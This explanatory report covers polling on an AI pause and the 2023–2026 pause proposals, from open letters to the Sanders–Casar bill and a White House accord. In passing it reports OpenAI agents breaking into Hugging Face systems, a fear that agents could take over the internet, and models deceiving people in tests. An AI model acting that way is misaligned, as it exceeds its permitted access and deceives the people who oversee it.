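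Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in a day, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions. A pause would let people keep the AI they already use and let development resume later, which "stopping completely" seems to rule out. Public First's respondents also could not choose a slowdown, so anyone who wanted one had to pick between pausing and carrying on. The pause option also included a reason, that AI is good enough now, which some supporters of a pause may not believe.

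Some people who fear AI don't support a pause. In Public First's American sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At least 15% of the sample must therefore have seen such a risk without choosing the pause.

### What people compare a pause with

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American non-profit that favours a cautious approach to AI, has tested how much the alternatives matter. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

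- **No regulation:** users would be responsible for anything illegal, and developers would face no new rules.
- **Guardrails:** developers would have to take safety measures, including some that prevent models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved it safe.

The ban is a conditional pause, despite its name. AIPI also asked respondents about new data centres in their own community, again offering two options at a time.

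| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation, or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data centres with no AI rules, or none at all | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Local data centres with no AI rules, or with guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

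In this survey, 63% of voters wanted to ban more powerful AI, but only 21% did when guardrails were offered as an alternative. The order of the questions probably didn't cause the drop, because by then respondents had read several questions about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, which should have made a ban more attractive.

The wording favoured guardrails, though, because AIPI described them as preventing extreme risks, which assumes that they would work. A respondent who doubted that anyone knows how to stop a model from evading human control had no way to say so. Options in the middle also tend to look reasonable, and AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, has described guardrails as a third way between stopping AI and leaving industry alone.

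Opposition to data centres was firmer, falling by only a third when guardrails were an option. This may be because the guardrails covered safety, security and help for workers, but not data centres' use of water or electricity.

Earlier in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". This is also a conditional pause, but on a narrower class of systems. Since 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% of the sample gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because a voter could see guardrails as the way companies would demonstrate control. But the statement mentioned no downsides or alternatives, and people tend to agree with statements like that.

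Other pollsters have found high support for a pause when they offered no alternative policy. Reason reports that YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI in April 2023, soon after the open letter. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 adults about a pause, until there are stronger regulations, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no argument against it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

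| Date | Pollster | Question | Share of Americans for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies show control: agree or disagree? | 82% |
| April 2023 | YouGov, in Reason | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI | Almost 70% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | A temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until AI is proved safe | Just under two thirds |
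| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Illegal until proved safe, or no regulation? | 63% |
| September 2026 | Public First, in The Blaze | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Illegal until proved safe, or guardrails? | 21% |

Support for an AI pause falls as the alternative offered becomes more attractive. The date of the poll seems to matter much less, since about two thirds of Americans backed a pause in both 2023 and 2025 when given no other option.

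### "Too fast" and what to do about it

Pollsters ask more often about the pace of AI than about a pause. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was developing too quickly.

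Earlier polls also found that most respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Half of the voters in another September poll, reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), agreed. The results differ partly because the polls offered different answers. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose a speed.

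People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want different remedies. In a July 2023 AIPI and YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. A later AIPI poll, which TIME described in 2024, found that 82% favored slowing down because of the risk of a catastrophe and 8% favored speeding up. Neither result shows how much slower people want AI to go.

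Pollsters have also asked about "careful" development, a weaker test because hardly anyone favours carelessness. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

Regulation has majority support in both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In AIPI's June survey, 65% wanted the government to require a safety review before companies release their most advanced models, and 22% preferred a voluntary one. Someone who wants a pause can also want more regulation, so these majorities don't show that the public opposes a pause.

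Pollsters differ on whether Americans have grown more worried about AI. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level of 40% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited. A year later, the figures were 52% and 9%. In AIPI's polls, the share of people who were concerned fell from 62% in July 2023 to 56% in June 2026, though AIPI drew the two samples differently. Most of the public's unease therefore dates from before the alarming events of 2026.

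### Opposition to superintelligence

More than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

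This is some of the best evidence that the public would accept a category ban, but people can oppose a product without supporting a law against it. Some of the 58% may also object more to the companies than to the product. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether to develop superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. A voter who distrusts OpenAI might accept a publicly run project.

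By 2024, AIPI polling that TIME described had similarly found that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted American policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. The word "quickly" makes that closer to a slowdown than to a ban.

### Samples and sponsors

AP-NORC and Pew recruit their panels by random sampling, so their results are the most reliable guide to the views of the whole population. AIPI used web panels, and Public First also polled online. Pollsters weight online samples to match the population by age, education or past vote, but people who sign up to answer surveys may differ from other people in ways that weighting does not correct.

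Polls of volunteers are much less reliable. Live Science asked its readers whether AI should reach the singularity, a hypothetical point at which it surpasses human intelligence, improves itself and escapes control. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that of the 1,787 who had responded, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and 30% wanted to delay it until there are proper safeguards. People who choose to answer a question about AI endangering humanity are probably more worried than most. Still, the poll let readers choose between stopping and delaying, which few representative polls do.

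Two of the sponsors have a position on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) advocates caution. Sponsorship doesn't seem to explain much of the variation in support for a pause, because the Future of Life Institute found slightly less support than Verasight did, and AIPI's own results include both the highest and the lowest figures. Sponsorship may have more influence on which results people hear about. The cover of AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) features the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, a result that also came from an agree-or-disagree statement with no opposing argument.

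### Why people who fear AI still want it

CBS News gives two reasons why worried Americans would not end AI. Most think the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and people also expect breakthroughs in medicine and science. The first reason is hard to combine with wanting a slowdown, because the United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China is already slower or slows down too.

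Pollsters have tested the China argument more thoroughly than any other by asking people to choose between leading and being careful, and caution usually gets more support. Besides the Fox News result, AIPI found in June 2024 that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. In Public First's poll, 53% of people in Canada and Britain would let their country fall behind for the sake of safety. Trump voters were less willing, and nearly half said the country must not fall behind even if keeping up means taking risks.

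People also rate competition below other goals when they can support several at once. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, while 22% think it is unimportant.

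Many Americans may be overestimating China's progress in AI. In the same June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is, although China's best models are some months behind. People who believe their country is already behind may overestimate the downsides of a pause.

None of these polls shows what Americans would want if China stopped as well. This gap is important because the protesters who demand a treaty are proposing a halt that includes China. A pollster could fill it by telling half the respondents that China had signed the same agreement, then comparing their answers with those of the other half.

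There is less evidence that hopes for medicine keep people from supporting a halt. CBS News found that many people are optimistic about medical discoveries, but that may not be why they don't support a halt, and a category ban could exempt medical AI.

Personal usefulness might matter too, since people are using AI more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. CBS News reports that more workers expect AI to make their jobs easier than harder, though they tend to expect fewer jobs overall.

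Neil Chilson, of the American think tank Abundance Institute, expects people to fear AI less as they use it more. He called the Politico results a classic technology panic and noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He thinks people have heard frightening stories but have not yet felt the benefits. So far, American opinion has not followed his prediction. Between 2025 and 2026, use rose, but Gallup also found more people saying that AI does more harm than good, with the greatest change among young adults. Chilson could still be right about individuals, because these surveys don't follow the same people over time. AI's usefulness may also explain why so few people want to stop it completely.

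Others think nobody can stop AI. A truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job told the Associated Press that he had no way to control it and that "it's going to evolve". Several Live Science readers commented that it was already too late. But people can believe AI is inevitable and still want it stopped. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans expect developers to build advanced AI anyway, yet nearly two thirds supported an immediate pause.

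If some people reject a halt only because they think it is impossible, opponents of a stop cannot cite their answers as separate evidence that the public wants AI to continue. These people are repeating the claims that societies rarely halt an invention and that governments would never agree, and they might change their minds if a halt began to look feasible.

### An experiment in seven countries

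In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people choose between packages of policies rather than asking about one policy at a time. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education.

Respondents considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, in random order. For each use, they read a balanced summary of the benefits and risks, then compared two imaginary proposals for regulating it, picking one and rating both from 1 to 7. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally, which makes eight possible combinations. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's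 choices without asking them to rank the features.

Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. If that was true of half the pairs, people chose safety over innovation in about 62% of the rest. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

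| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
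| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

People who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, cared more about safety. Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose. Well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers put less weight on safety than everyone else. If policymakers think like the rest of that group, they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

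Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the main approaches to AI regulation differ from what citizens want, especially in the United States, whose government stresses innovation and leaves much to the market. Their experiment is good evidence about the kind of regulation people prefer. It can't show whether people prefer regulation to a halt, because none of the regulatory packages included a pause or a ban. The packages also concerned particular uses of AI, so respondents who wanted nobody to build superintelligence could not say so.

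The results are discouraging for a treaty because the only two publics that don't prefer international rules are those of the United States and China, the countries that would have to lead one. Other American polls suggest a divided country. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently. When AIPI asked about shared safety standards and allowed people to say they were unsure, 55% were in favour and 26% against.

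### First and second choices

Colson said in 2024 that his polling showed voters did not see stopping AI as an option and overwhelmingly wanted guardrails. In AIPI's 2026 figures, guardrails were also Americans' first choice, though AIPI wrote the options. But Americans preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and even Republicans preferred the ban, by 56% to 24%. Voters might therefore move towards a pause if they came to think that guardrails were failing or that Congress would never pass any.

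Opposition to creating AI at all seems to be a minority view, although pollsters rarely ask about it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 46.2% rejected the idea that humanity should not have the power to create it. But only 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

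The evidence from other countries is mixed. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interprets a nine-country survey as showing that people want rules, not bans. But Public First found that about half of adults in Britain, France, Spain and Germany favour a pause. Both could be right if Europeans, like Americans, prefer rules when rules are an option.

Global surveys differ even on people's general mood. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more concern than excitement across 25 countries. The two pollsters covered different countries and asked different questions, and a person can like AI and still worry about it. Public First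 polled only in North America and western Europe, so its results don't show opinion in China or India, where Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest preference for safety over innovation.

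## How far have proposals to pause AI got?

In September 2026, nearly half of Americans in one poll said AI developers should pause, and the heads of several leading AI companies said development should slow down. No government has passed a law requiring either. The proposals have attracted more powerful supporters since 2023, but the most powerful have asked for something milder than a pause.

| Date | Proposal | What it would do | Type |
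|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | Stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Pause |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Conditional pause on one kind of AI |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Develop the tools to slow AI later | Preparation |
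| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Improve models more slowly, with outside evaluators watching | Slowdown |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence for good, and pause advanced AI until there are federal rules | Halt of one kind of AI, and a conditional pause |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Add audits and internal controls | None of these |

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

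The Future of Life Institute (2023) published its open letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the six months to agree on shared safety protocols and independent oversight. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company could have met much of the demand without changing its plans. Musk, the best-known signatory, launched the rival laboratory xAI that July. One of the lesser demands made progress in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

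The institute's October 2025 statement was narrower. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and described them as a bipartisan coalition.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement would have allowed developers to train large models that fell short of superintelligence. But its pause could have lasted indefinitely, whereas the letter's could have ended after six months. The statement also left open who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and no government adopted it.

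### A letter from inside the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from an AI slowdown. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), its conditions were that its global peers agree to the slowdown and that there be a way to enforce it.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

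The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator thezvi backed the request but was more struck by the fear behind it, concluding that many of the people building AI expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

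The request was modest for people so worried, and competition helps explain why. Industry leaders were coming to agree that they might need to slow down, but no laboratory could do so alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Starting with the tools also makes practical sense, because secure monitoring chips are still years away and governments that wait until they want a pause may find that they can't verify it.

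The government's next step, in early August, was to introduce a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, a smaller step than the employees had asked for. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the terms were still unclear in mid-September and that industry observers doubted the review would have much force.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

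In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

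His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

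The second step needs government help, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wants an exemption from that law. It also describes four levels of cooperation with China within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A full pause is therefore the most distant stage of Amodei's plan, though in November he still called pausing infeasible and undesirable.

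Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Delaying public release would not have prevented the July incident, since OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

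State lawmakers wanted the companies to go further. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called on all the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The New Indian Express article makes two good objections to Amodei's plan. He wants American companies to slow down, yet he wants chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to put China further behind. But in the game model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. If the model is right, showing Beijing evidence of the danger, which Amodei covers in one sentence, would do more to bring about an agreement than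 limiting its chips.

The other objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei compares a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement with the missile limits of the Cold War. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast AI is improving itself. Evaluators inside would see much more, which is why Amodei puts them first, but China would have to let them in too.

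### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed going much further than the companies. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September and unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

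*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The other is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government.

The first definition might cover some models already on sale, which match skilled people at many kinds of mental work. The definition seems to have become stricter by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that exceeds human performance across most tasks. Regulators would still have to decide when a steadily improving model met that definition.

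The bill also bans what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but researchers have repeatedly found existing models deceiving people in tests. How strictly the department read the deception clause could matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

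The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. This condition would be easier to verify than the 2025 statement's, because it depends on officials finishing a job and not on scientists agreeing. But a government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that wanted AI quickly could end it by writing weak rules.

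People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to hand over their technology for the government to destroy. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on any of these. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear arms.

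Some current employees of AI companies support the bill. In the Associated Press' *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, says the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But some AI safety campaigners hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

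The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled and that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, such as audits or a compulsory off switch. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, but Sanders intends to reintroduce this one when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control Congress, but they are divided over a pause, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

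### The case from competition with China

Trump believes AI will decide which country leads the world. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. A week later he said the race would have no second place. On this view, a country that accepts a delay risks everything and gets nothing in return. He also expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution, so in his view slowing it would reduce Americans' economic growth even without competition from China.

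He also distrusts the people asking for restrictions. He described international regulation as a "globalist scheme to control" AI and compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he calls a hoax. After Amodei's essay, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express article cites an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually get regulation written for their own benefit. His argument does not help supporters of a slowdown, since the leading companies might want rules that keep out smaller rivals.

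Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States would "lose the race to China", which he considered a danger to all Americans. He wanted lawmakers to meet AI companies' executives first, and to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, without smothering innovation. But another Republican, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, called for a special session on AI.

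Competition is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone, since a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, but it is a weaker argument against a pause that both countries keep. Trump gave a different reason for not cooperating with China, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." But a country in the lead can delay with less risk, and it has more to offer in a negotiation than one that has fallen behind.

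Trump's view also gives little weight to the possibility that the winner loses control of the AI it has built, which is the main reason people give for slowing down. His position is more reasonable if that seems unlikely.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an agreement about AI safety at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

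- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including during training.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Nothing in these commitments limits how fast they develop AI.

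The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

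They also disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents.

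The accord could still help a later slowdown. Having outside auditors who know what a company is training is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, and any pause would need such auditors. But under the accord, an auditor who found a serious problem could report it only to the company's own board.

### The United Nations, China and Europe

The day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council and said their companies would slow down if safety required it. Altman argued that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Their requests to governments were more cautious. Altman wanted international standards for measuring what AI can do, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI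 to make biological weapons.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on the technology, told the Security Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature", he said. "It is the product of choices." That is a fair point about Altman and Amodei, who run two of the companies leading the race. They would reply that their choices depend on what their rivals do, which is why they went to the council.

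China's government did not welcome the slowdown either. Ruwitch reports in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* that, after Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for open and inclusive development and said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls made this accusation easy to make.

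In its reply, Beijing rejected Amodei's terms more than caution itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would follow the government, which has its own interest in safety. Its "worst nightmare", he said, would be a Chinese model attacking a critical Chinese system. When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which would help them manage an accident but would not limit development.

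The European Commission has more legal power over AI companies than any American agency. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. The Act regulates frontier models, but it does not pause their development or limit how fast companies may improve them. In 2025 European companies asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act itself, and that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

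### From endorsement to an actual pause

Companies can endorse a pause for years without carrying one out. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models, delay their release, or both, if the models outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises.

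A company's lobbying is a better guide to what it wants than its public statements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation, even though its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised in November to make passing such laws one of his top priorities.

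The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of these proposals that would force anyone to pause, and it has not become law. Some American states have enacted safety laws for frontier AI, but the lawmakers who wrote them had to ask the laboratories to agree on a pace, which suggests that the laws can't impose one.

Governments can sometimes restrict access to a model without a law written for that purpose. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. These measures kept customers from using particular models, but the companies could still develop new ones.

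The companies have also held back some of their own work. OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

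Anthropic's delay is the closest any of these companies has publicly come to the pause proposed in 2023, because it affects training and not just release. But it covers one model at one company, which chose the length itself and can end the delay when it likes. The delay is six weeks, less than a quarter of the time the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models during the autumn and said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it.

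## What could win political support for a pause?

Many Americans would accept a pause in AI development, but no government has ordered one. In December 2026 a new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, began campaigning for a halt, using the American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as its model. That movement won most of the public votes on its proposal, but the freeze never took effect as proposed, and historians still disagree about whether the movement changed arms policy.

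### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1979 some American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told activists that December to ask both superpowers to stop together. If they asked for that, she recalled saying, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but keep the ones they had. The halt had no end date, though Forsberg saw it as a first step towards large cuts.

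*The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, describes a four-year plan for the freeze campaign. Organisers would win over peace groups, then other interest groups, then middle America, and only then take the issue into elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot early, in November 1980, and 59 of 62 towns approved it, including most of those that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. In June 1982 nearly a million people marched for a freeze in New York. That autumn ten states held referendums, covering about a third of the American electorate, and only Arizona voted no. California, Reagan's home state, approved the freeze by 52% to 48% after he had campaigned against it there. Support averaged 72% across five national polls in 1983.

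Congress was harder to win over. A House committee backed the freeze by 26 votes to 9 in June 1982, with seven Republicans in favour (The Christian Science Monitor, *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). But in August the full House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that Reagan supported. It called for a freeze only after both countries had sharply cut their forces to equal levels, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

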